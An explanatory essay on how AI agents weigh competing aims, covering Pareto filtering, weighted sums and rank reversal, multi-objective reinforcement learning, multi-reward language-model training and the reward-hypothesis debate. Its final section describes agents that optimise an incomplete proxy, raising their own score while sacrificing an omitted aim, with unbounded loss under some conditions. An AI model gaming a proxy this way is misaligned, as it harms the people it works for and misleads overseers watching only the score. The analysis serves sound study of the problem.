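# How AI agents trade off competing aims, and when a person should decide

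## What is delegated when an AI agent chooses between competing aims

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as searching, booking or buying, rather than only giving advice. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Many of the errands people might give an agent involve several aims, which often conflict. For example, the fastest train may cost the most, or the cheapest supplier may run the dirtiest factory. Whoever does the errand has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another, so a person who delegates the errand usually delegates part of that decision too, whether or not they meant to.

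Suppose a traveller tells an agent "get me there", and three routes lead to the destination:

| Route | Travel time | Scenery (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Valley road | 80 minutes | 4 |
| Coast road | 95 minutes | 9 |

The instruction "Get me there" does not specify which route is best. A traveller on the way to a job interview would want the motorway, but on the first day of a holiday the same traveller might accept 35 extra minutes to drive along the coast. Better maps and fresher traffic data would not help, because they don't show which route the traveller would prefer.

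An attribute is a feature of an option that bears on the choice, here travel time and scenery. The objective is the quantity a designer or user sets the agent to maximise or minimise. If the objective is travel time alone, the agent takes the motorway and ignores scenery. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what the user cares about. The scenery score is a proxy for the view the traveller cares about. Travel time can also be a proxy, if the traveller's real concern is to arrive rested. A weight is a number that sets how much one aim counts relative to the others, and a weighted sum is a score made by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results.

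The last term, Pareto-optimal, describes an option when no other option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. All three routes are Pareto-optimal because, in any pair, the faster route is less scenic. The motorway is 20 minutes faster than the valley road but three points less scenic, and 35 minutes faster than the coast road but eight points less scenic. The valley road is 15 minutes faster than the coast road but five points less scenic.

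Now add a farm lane that takes 90 minutes and scores 3 for scenery. The valley road is better on both counts, so the agent can rule out the lane without knowing anything about the traveller. The test is weak because it can do little more than remove routes like this. A nine-hour mountain track with a scenery score of 10 would also be Pareto-optimal, though hardly anyone would want it for this journey. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) makes the general point that one Pareto-optimal option can still be clearly preferable to another. To choose among the three remaining routes, the agent needs information that is not in the table.

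A company's purchasing agent faces the same difficulty. Suppose it is ordering packaging and must weigh cost, quality and emissions. The price is in the quotation, but the agent may have to judge quality by the share of past deliveries that the warehouse rejected, and emissions by a figure that the supplier reports about itself, both of which are proxies. If the cheapest supplier has the highest emissions and the most reliable one charges the most, every supplier on the list may be Pareto-optimal. The agent also has no single user. A purchasing manager gives the instruction, the finance department sets the budget, and the board may have published an emissions target that neither of them had in mind.

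### Wanting, computing and deciding

Discussions of such cases tend to conflate three questions: what the user wants, how the agent computes a choice, and who has the authority to settle the trade-off. Answering one does not answer the others. An agent might correctly predict that an employee would enjoy the coast road, while the employer, who pays for the time, has never agreed to the extra 35 minutes. A traveller might give an agent full authority to choose, and the agent might then misjudge the traveller's tastes. An agent can also calculate flawlessly using weights that nobody with authority over the trade-off chose.

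Wang describes two real systems that show how differently designers can distribute these tasks. In a self-driving car, the planning software compares possible paths many times over a journey. It typically scores each path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers, rather than passengers or nearby cyclists, choose the weights by running test scenarios and looking for values that make the car reliable across driving conditions. According to Wang, no one claims that these weights amount to a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

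Wang's other case is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Offering each organ across a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it lengthens transport, which raises cost and the risk to the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues tested hundreds of allocation rules in a simulation built on historical transplant records. One rule ranked candidates across the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Once someone sets that penalty, the rule produces a single ranking for every organ that arrives, without further judgement. The researchers identified the rules that were Pareto-optimal on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the spread of transplants across levels of severity. They did not say how large the penalty should be, and they left the choice among the Pareto-optimal rules to the policy community. The computation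 is as automatic as in the car, but here the people responsible for the trade-off decide it.

Payment engineers face a version of the same problem, because today's payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the overview of a technical standard for purchases by agents, lists what becomes uncertain when an agent makes the purchase: whether the user authorized this particular purchase, whether the request reflects the user's true intent, and who is accountable if the transaction turns out to be fraudulent or wrong. It rightly treats authority and intent as separate questions. The detailed specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, deals mainly with proof of authority and does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

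### Three ways to share the decision

Designers divide the work between person and agent in a few standard ways. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot complete a decision without a person's input. In the payment specification's "Human Present" mode, for example, the user sees the finished checkout and explicitly approves both the purchase and the payment. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a driver can overrule a navigation system that has just changed the route.

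A standing instruction is a set of limits or priorities that a person sets in advance, within which the agent decides alone. The specification's "Human Not Present" mode works this way. The user approves a set of constraints on a screen that ordinary, predictable code must run without a language model. The user then leaves the session, according to *Flow Examples*, a companion page to the specification. The agent fills a basket with goods it calculates will fit the task, and the merchant issues a signed checkout. The agent signs for the purchase with its own cryptographic key. The merchant's software tests the checkout against each constraint and must return an error if any test fails. The specification also recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows.

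These checks establish that a purchase is within the user's limits, but not that it is the best purchase within them. If the traveller had said "no more than 90 minutes", both the motorway and the valley road would have passed, and the agent would still have had to choose between time and scenery. Asking a person to approve one finished checkout at the end also doesn't let them settle the trade-off. They can accept or refuse that purchase, but the agent has already set aside the other options, which they may never see.

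### What agents book and buy now

The most widely used consumer agent in autumn 2026 was Muse, which Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, launched on 8 September for adults in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a lower bill and make purchases, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It checks with the user before it buys anything or sends an email, which puts a human in the loop for those steps. It also shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do, so a user who reads it can supervise some of the other steps from on the loop. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate gatekeeping program, Sentinel, that lets low-risk tasks through and stops to ask before anything consequential. Meta largely decides which tasks count as consequential.

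OpenAI followed in November with Wallet, which connects to the main card networks and lets agents pay under a standing instruction, within limits that the customer sets. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports the launch alongside a test by Visa. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Spending limits would not have prevented these errors, because the agents had failed to find out what the user wanted.

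Retailers also limit what an agent can do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that agents can buy outright from the shopping channel QVC, that the fashion group Tapestry offers its goods through Google's AI tools but does not let agents check out on its own site, and that Amazon blocks other companies' agents. An agent may therefore have an Amazon customer's full permission and still be unable to buy the best option on its list.

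Delegated buying is growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its merchant network over the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Forter counts only orders that an agent carries through from finding the product to paying for it. The sums are still tiny. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) cites figures from the payment company Stripe, which recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so agents accounted for roughly 0.05% of spending.

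People use AI much more to look for products than to buy them. PYMNTS counts about 61 million US consumers who begin their shopping research with it. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cites data from the security company HUMAN in which Muse alone makes 72% of daily requests by AI agents, and 84% of those requests go to product and search pages. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. But an agent that cuts two hundred laptops down to three has already traded price against quality, even if a person makes the purchase.

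### The popular answer: people write the weights

One common view of who should decide is that people should set the weight given to each aim and the machine should do the arithmetic. The commentator Bill Schmarzo argues for this view vigorously in his essay *Making Values Computable* (2026). When someone tells him that AI should reflect human values, he asks for the weights. He argues that a person who says safety matters more than speed has not told a machine anything it can use until they say how much more.

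His example is a drive across Iowa from Des Moines to Cedar Rapids, with a choice between the interstate, I-80, and the calmer Highway 30. He gives safety 60%, travel time 30% and scenery 10%, so that

route score = 0.60 × safety + 0.30 × speed + 0.10 × scenery,

and Highway 30 comes out ahead. He then keeps the map and the software fixed and changes only the weights. A driver in a hurry puts 0.80 on travel time and 0.20 on road conditions, and gets I-80. One with precious cargo puts 0.50 on safety, spreads the rest over road conditions, scenery and distance, and gets Highway 30. A third, with a free Saturday, puts 0.80 on scenery and historic sites, and the software plots a detour past a windmill in Pella and the Amana Colonies. When priorities change, the driver changes the numbers and nobody has to retrain anything.

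This approach has much in its favor, because it separates the computing from the choice of what to compute and gives that choice to the person who has to live with the result. The user can inspect and revise the weights, which a passenger in a self-driving car usually cannot do. Schmarzo also denies reducing human values to arithmetic. "Weighting is a human act," he writes, and the mathematics only puts it into effect.

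This view has several difficulties. Schmarzo and his wife had already chosen Highway 30 when he put what he calls rough numbers on the choice, so the weights may have only described the decision rather than guided it. Many users will never write any weights. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies that situation in shopping experiments. Its standard prompt tells the agent that the shopper has no particular requirements and that it should judge what would suit a typical person, so the agent has to decide the trade-off itself.

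Others doubt that a person's stated priorities are the right place to start. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as basic, either in describing how people decide or in specifying how an AI system should decide. Wang is concerned with hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good, because a weighted score cannot represent that relation. Some choices also burden other people, as driving does by putting them at risk, and it is doubtful that one user is entitled to set the weights for those choices.

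Schmarzo gives no safety, speed or scenery scores for his two roads, so a reader cannot check that weights of 60, 30 and 10 favour Highway 30. The result depends on the scale for each attribute as well as on the weights. It also depends on the decision to multiply the scores by the weights and add them up, which is only one of the rules an agent could use.

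## Ways of turning several aims into one decision

Minutes and scenery points have no common unit, so an agent must put them on the same scale before adding them up. A common method gives the worst option on the list 0 for each attribute and the best option 1, and places the others in proportion between them. The motorway takes 60 minutes and the coast road 95, so for speed they get 1 and 0. The valley road is 15 minutes faster than the coast road, so it gets 15/35, or about 0.43. For scenery, the motorway has 1 point, the valley road 4 and the coast road 9, so they get 0, 3/8 (0.375) and 1.

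Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on scenery. Each route's score is then w × speed + (1 − w) × scenery:

| Route | Speed | Scenery | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Valley road | 0.43 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Coast road | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

No value of w makes the valley road the choice. Its score is a weighted average of 0.43 and 0.375, so it never exceeds 0.43. The motorway scores w and the coast road scores 1 − w, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more. Yet the valley road is Pareto-optimal and a sensible choice for a traveller who can spare 20 extra minutes but not 35.

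The valley road never wins because it offers slightly too little scenery for the extra time it takes. Going from the motorway to the coast road adds 35 minutes and eight points of scenery. At that rate, an 80-minute road would need a scenery score of about 5.6, and the valley road scores only 4. If it scored 6, it would win when the two weights were about equal. Mathematicians call the options that can win under some set of weights the convex hull. Here the hull contains only the motorway and the coast road, although all three roads are Pareto-optimal.

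Paquette-Greenbaum and Yu (2026), in *LLM Agents for Combinatorial Efficient Frontiers*, accepted this limit when they built a system in which a language model writes algorithms for choosing investments. To show investors the range of trade-offs between risk and return, they moved the weight step by step from 0 to 1 and solved the problem again each time. They knew this would miss any portfolio off the convex hull, but the weighted sum took less computation, and they judged that investors rarely need the exact shape of the trade-off. For the three routes, the same procedure would return the motorway and the coast road but miss the road in between.

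### Limits, priorities and distance from an ideal

Pareto filtering, which removes options like the farm lane, keeps all three routes, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing among them.

Another rule sets a limit on some aims and optimises another. For example, "at most 85 minutes, then the most scenic" excludes the coast road and picks the valley road over the motorway, by 4 scenery points to 1. Engineers call this the ε-constraint method, and Paquette-Greenbaum and Yu recommend it for problems where the user needs to see the full range of options. It can select any Pareto-optimal route if the limit is set to that route's travel time. People also find limits easy to state, since budgets and arrival times take that form. The drawback is that the rule considers only whether a route meets the limit, not by how much. It rejects an 86-minute road with perfect scenery but treats travel times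 of 61 and 84 minutes as equally good.

A lexicographic rule ranks the aims in strict order and uses a lower aim only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The agent picks the motorway if time ranks first and the coast road if scenery does. Exact ties are rare, so with time first, the agent would reject a road one minute slower than the motorway however beautiful it was. The choice therefore depends a lot on how finely the agent measures. If it sorts travel times into half-hour bands, the motorway and the valley road both fall between 60 and 89 minutes, and the agent picks the valley road because it is more scenic.

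Another approach measures how far each option falls short of an ideal. The ideal here would be 60 minutes with a scenery score of 9, which no road offers. On the rescaled attributes that is a 1 for speed and a 1 for scenery. Chebyshev distance, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, judges an option by its largest shortfall. If both aims count equally, the calculation is:

- motorway: shortfalls of 0 and 1, so the distance is 1
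- valley road: shortfalls of 0.57 and 0.625, so the distance is 0.625
- coast road: shortfalls of 1 and 0, so the distance is 1

The valley road wins because it is closest to the ideal. The choice still depends on weights, since the agent can multiply each shortfall by a weight before it looks for the largest. The valley road wins if the weight on speed is between about 0.38 and 0.64, while the coast road wins below that range and the motorway wins above it. Oddly, making the valley road five minutes faster would not improve its score, because the rule counts only the largest shortfall, which is in scenery.

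Other distances give intermediate results. Straight-line distance puts the valley road at 0.85 and the others at 1, so it still wins, but by less. If the agent adds the shortfalls, the valley road comes to 1.20 and loses, because adding shortfalls is the same as taking a weighted sum. An article in HKUST Business Review applies straight-line distance to ride-hailing, where a platform matches drivers to passengers and has aims for revenue, service quality and waiting time. The researchers find the ideal by optimising each aim alone, then weight each aim by how far current results fall short of it. If service quality slips, the system favours higher-rated drivers until quality recovers.

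None of these rules is neutral, because they differ in how far a strength in one aim can make up for a weakness in another. With a weighted sum, enough scenery can make up for any delay, whereas a lexicographic rule that ranks travel time first would reject a route that is one minute slower, however scenic it is. A person who writes down weights without saying which rule they belong to has not settled how far one aim can make up for another.

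### A weight depends on its scale

Weights are also meaningless without the scale they apply to. Suppose the traveller gives speed a weight of 0.6 and scenery 0.4. On the three routes the motorway wins, 0.6 to the coast road's 0.4. Now suppose the map service adds a fourth route, a detour through an industrial estate that takes 165 minutes and scores 1 for scenery. Nobody would take it, since the motorway has the same scenery and takes 105 minutes less. But it is now the slowest route on the list, so it gets the 0 for speed, and the other routes move up:

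| Route | Speed before | Score before | Speed after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Valley road | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Coast road | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Detour | not listed | not listed | 0 | 0 |

The coast road now ranks first, 0.8 to 0.6, and the motorway has fallen to third, even though the traveller's weights, the roads and the traffic have not changed. Decision analysts call this a rank reversal.

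Converting the weights back into minutes shows why. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the total score. With three routes, the 0.6 weight for speed covered a range of 35 minutes, so one point of scenery was worth about 2.9 minutes. With the detour on the list, the same weight covers 105 minutes, and a point of scenery is worth 8.75 minutes. The coast road takes about 4.4 minutes longer than the motorway for each extra point of scenery, so it scores lower than the motorway before the detour is added and higher afterwards.

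Pareto filtering before rescaling would remove the detour and prevent this reversal. It would keep the nine-hour mountain track with a scenery score of 10, because that track is Pareto-optimal, and adding the track to the original three routes also makes the coast road beat the motorway, by 0.91 to 0.60. Chebyshev distance has the same problem because it uses the same rescaled numbers. With equal weights, adding the detour changes its winner from the valley road to the coast road. The rule "at most 85 minutes, then the most scenic" still selects the valley road, because it uses minutes directly.

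Anyone who can add options to an agent's list, such as a booking site or a seller, could therefore alter the agent's choice without changing the user's weights. Designers can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, or by asking users for a rate of exchange instead of a percentage. A rate such as "I would drive four extra minutes for one more point of scenery" means the same thing whatever else is on the list, while the meaning of "speed matters 60%" depends on the other options.

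### Choices made in many steps

An agent must often act many times under uncertainty, with consequences that add up, rather than choose once among options with known attributes. Engineers frequently use reinforcement learning for such problems. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible.

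Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the usual single-number, or scalar, reward with a vector, a list with one number for each objective. For example, a leg of a drive that loses 12 minutes and gains two points for scenery might have a reward of (−12, 2). The agent adds up these vectors over the journey to get its return, and a policy's value is the average return it produces. A utility function then turns the vector into a single number. This function can be linear, such as a weighted sum, or non-linear, such as a score based on Chebyshev distance.

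Hayes and colleagues argue for keeping the objectives separate because engineers who combine them into a single reward usually have to tune it by trial and error. To control a reservoir, for example, an engineer might set a large penalty for floods, a reward for electricity and a smaller penalty for each day that farmers go short of water. The engineer trains the agent, looks at the result, adjusts the numbers and tries again until the behaviour seems acceptable. This explores only a few of the possible trade-offs, and it leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to a government or a water board. The numbers are also hard to adjust, since doubling the reward for electricity does not double the electricity. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly while losing little torque. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, but the second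 tried several utility functions and found better control policies.

A linear utility function is sometimes right. If a company buys and sells all the goods in question on an open market, the weights are simply their prices. Otherwise, designers must settle a question that does not arise with a weighted sum, which is whether to average first or to apply the utility function first. Writing G for the return and E for the average over chance, the two possibilities are:

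- the utility of the average outcome, u(E[G]), known as scalarised expected returns
- the average utility of the outcomes, E[u(G)], known as expected scalarised returns

Hayes and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival on one day makes up for a late one on another, so the commuter can judge a route by its average. If the employer fines every late arrival, each single day has to go well. The single result also matters to a patient who will undergo a treatment only once, because a good average doesn't help them.

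The three routes show how much it can matter whether utility is calculated before or after averaging. Let a trip's utility be the lower of its two rescaled scores, which is 1 minus its Chebyshev distance. The valley road then has a utility of 0.375. A commuter who tosses a coin each morning between the motorway and the coast road averages 77.5 minutes and 5 points of scenery over a year, which beats the valley road on both counts. The utility of that average is 0.5, so the coin is the better policy if averaging comes first. But every trip scores 0 on either speed or scenery, so the average utility is 0, the worst possible. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) contains a similar case, in which one policy averages 50% more than its rival on both objectives but has zero utility every time it is carried out. With a linear utility function, the order makes no difference.

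Average utility is harder to optimise. Standard algorithms depend on splitting a plan's value into the immediate reward and the value of everything that follows. With a non-linear utility function, these two parts can't simply be added together, because the value of what follows depends on what has already happened. For example, an agent with a limit on total travel time has to remember how long the first leg took when choosing the second.

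Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third possibility, applying the utility function at every step, and argue that some problems need all three at once. They imagine three workers with different skills who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, a moderate dose every day does harm over a month, and small doses can do harm over years. The most skilled worker receives a dose of about 17.5 a day on the most dangerous task, well below the level of 25 around which daily harm rises steeply. After 30 days, the total is about 525, well above the level of 400 around which monthly harm rises steeply. Each of the three criteria led to a different work schedule, and considering them together led to a fourth. Mertens and colleagues say that existing methods do not optimise for several timescales at once.

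### Several rewards in the training of language models

The same difficulties now arise in training the language models that many agents run on. Developers want answers that are correct, short, clear and in the right format, and they usually give a separate reward for each. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several models trained on a weighted sum of rewards. One is *Kimi k1.5*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose developers added a reward for length to the main reward, with an explicit weight. According to the review, these methods share the problem of keeping one component from dominating the rest.

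Scale is part of that problem. A popular training method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, adds up each answer's rewards, and rescales the total to show how many standard deviations it is from the group's average. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that this discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their rescaled scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer earns both rewards, the scores are the same, so the model learns no more from the better answer. The researchers instead rescaled each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system for suggesting changes to images that does the same with five rewards, so that one with large numbers does not dominate the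 total.

Even with the scales corrected, changing the weights may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). To make correctness matter more, they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On one set of competition problems, the share of answers over the limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, because writing briefly is easier to learn than solving the problems and the model kept maximising the easier reward. They saw a clear difference only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

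A rule closer to a threshold, which gave the model the length reward only for correct answers, worked better. The model's accuracy on those problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight had steadier effects under this rule. *SAW* (2026) instead addresses the same imbalance by changing the weights during training, because some rewards stop improving long before others.

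Other developers have tried to build priorities into the reward, with mixed success. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with a reward of up to 1 point for the answer and up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right documents. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, however good the search. When the gap between answers is smaller, the worse answer can still score higher. For example, an answer worth 0.6 with a perfect search gets 0.85, which beats an answer worth 0.8 with a useless search. The researchers chose 0.25 after testing several values on saved runs to see how often such reversals occurred.

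*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses "lexicographic rewards" to train a model to propose scientific ideas. A checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets, which gives the model something to learn from early in training. This formula can favor an idea that meets fewer primary items, which a strict lexicographic order would not allow. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7, while one that meets all five primary items earns 5.

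In the most systematic comparison, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models for accuracy, brevity and clarity with nine established ways of combining objectives, including a weighted sum and a version of Chebyshev distance. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. On one small Qwen model, nearly every method made the answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. On a slightly newer Qwen model, most methods improved all three objectives and only the weighted sum sacrificed one. Chebyshev distance can select options that a weighted sum misses, but this theoretical advantage did not protect accuracy on the first model.

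Lu and Jiang argue that a training step improves an objective when the answers that do well on it also tend to do well on the combined score. For example, a model might give either a long correct answer or a short, clear, wrong one, with equal rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The wrong answer earns two points and the correct one earns one, so each step makes the wrong answer more likely. Lu and Jiang designed a controller that raises an objective's weight only when its link to the combined score becomes too weak. Final accuracy on a mathematics test was 43.5% with the controller, compared with 35.8% under the weighted sum, though it was still below its peak.

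Pareto methods did not solve the problem either. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) introduced a fast algorithm with a proof that it converges to a point where no small change would improve every objective at once. In Lu and Jiang's comparison, the algorithm failed to learn on both small models. This does not contradict the proof, since a point can meet that condition and still be bad on every objective.

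### Whether one number can be enough

These technical choices reflect a long-running dispute about whether a single number can represent everything an agent should aim for. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it can. His reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021) and suggested that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. They acknowledged that agents may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also preferred a general method to special ones for multi-objective problems, because a solution to the general problem covers the special cases.

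Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for vectors are the more general ones, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. They pointed out that linear weights cannot reach some Pareto-optimal solutions, as with the valley road, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also noted that an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off hunger for hours or days. Separate bodily systems handle the two, and in their view no single reward signal could handle both.

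The valley road objection rules out linear weights, but not every single score. The valley road scores highest on 1 minus the Chebyshev distance, which is also a single number. The lexicographic objection holds for quantities that can vary continuously, but for a finite list of options, a large enough weight on the first aim reproduces the order. When an agent makes one choice among known options, some single score can represent any consistent ranking of them. It is harder to say whether a reward that the agent collects step by step, and averages over chance, can do the same.

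Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answered it with a theorem, which they also formalised in the proof checker Lean. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect may be a lottery such as "a 50% chance of the coast road and a 50% chance of the motorway". A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

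- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third prospect C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
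- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, γ, that depends only on that event.

A limit on total travel time violates the last axiom. The traveller prefers the scenic second leg after a quick first leg but the fast second leg after a slow one, so putting the same first leg before both options can reverse the preference between them. Designers can often fix this by including the time already spent in the information used to compute the reward.

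The independence axiom is harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues consider an automated taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and show that goals that limit an average can break the axiom. Suppose a company choosing among the three routes wants the most scenic trips possible, with an average time of at most 80 minutes. It prefers the valley road to the coast road, which is over the limit. If drivers take the motorway for half their trips, the valley mixture averages 70 minutes and 2.5 points of scenery, and the coast mixture averages 77.5 minutes and 5 points. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with the coast road, which violates independence.

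Continuity also fails. The company ranks the valley road first, the motorway second and the coast road last. But any mixture of the valley and coast roads averages more than 80 minutes, however small the coast road's share. Every such mixture is worse than the motorway, and the valley road alone is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as the motorway.

The company's best plan is to send drivers along the coast road on four trips in seven and along the motorway on the other three. That averages exactly 80 minutes and about 5.6 points of scenery, compared with the valley road's 4. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that a scalar reward can always be maximised without mixing options in this way. A reward that valued a point of scenery at exactly 4.375 minutes would make the two roads equal, but it would then rate every mixture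 of them as highly as the four-to-three one. The paper concludes that goals with constraints of this kind refute the reward hypothesis, but that having several drives does not by itself refute it.

Whether that makes the hypothesis false depends on what counts as a goal. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* treats natural tasks that no standard scalar reward can express, including multi-objective and risk-averse ones, as refutations. A defender could reply that preferences that violate independence are irrational and that no agent should adopt them, but this is hard to accept for a rule as ordinary as an 80-minute average. Completeness is also open to doubt because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it excludes goals involving values that nobody can rank against each other.

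The theorem also concerns only what a reward can express, whereas *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the interest in rewards has come from how easy they make the computation. People who must live with an agent's choices also care why it made them. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase. A robot with a single score could report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. If it kept its objectives separate, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then object that the robot had overestimated the risk, or that a slight bump would have been acceptable to save the vase.

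## Why optimising one measure sacrifices what it leaves out

Even if a single score could represent everything a person wants, the score an agent receives is usually incomplete, because designers tend to include what they can measure. Leaving an aim out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. This does little harm if the aim doesn't compete with the others, but aims often compete for money, time or attention. The agent can then raise its score by shifting resources from the omitted aim to the measured ones.

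Suppose a purchasing agent has 12 units of effort to divide among cost (haggling over prices), quality (testing samples) and sustainability (checking how factories dispose of their waste). Each aim adds the square root of the effort spent on it to the total value for the company, so the first unit spent on an aim adds 1 and the fourth adds only 0.27. The best split is 4, 4, 4, which is worth 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the agent's objective omits sustainability, it chooses 6, 6, 0, which is worth only 2.45 + 2.45 + 0 = 4.90 to the company.

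The table follows an agent that starts with 8 units on sustainability and gradually moves them to the other two aims:

| Effort on sustainability | Effort on cost and on quality (each) | Agent's score | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 0 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The agent's score rises at every step. The company's value also rises at first, because 8 units was too much to spend on sustainability, but then falls. The last unit alone lowers it by 0.79. A manager who watched only the score would see steady progress. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

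The size of the loss depends on how badly the company needs the missing aim. With square roots, having no sustainability adds zero to the total value, which is the least it can add. With logarithms, each halving of the effort spent on an aim lowers the value by 0.69, so the loss has no limit. The best split is still 4, 4, 4, now worth 4.16. If the agent leaves 0.01 units on sustainability, the value drops to −1.02, and if it leaves 0.0001 units, to −5.63. The cut from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the agent's own score by less than 0.002. Logarithms are the better model for an indispensable aim, such as not poisoning factory workers.

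### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective leads to unlimited losses. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a constraint, such as a budget, limits which combinations are possible. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to increase the proxy's value as far as it can. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

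Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as the third does in the 6, 6, 0 split. If one were higher, the robot could still take a little from it to raise a mentioned attribute, so the process would not have settled. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable.

The second theorem covers the disasters. It involves two conditions:

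- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it. If the first condition fails, this result is no longer guaranteed for some proxy and some way of optimising it.

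The logarithmic example meets both conditions if each attribute's level is the logarithm of the effort spent on it. Any of the three levels can fall without limit, but none can exceed the logarithm of 12, so the total can be high only if no level is very low. In the square-root example, the loss is limited because sustainability reaches its minimum while the company still has a value of 4.90.

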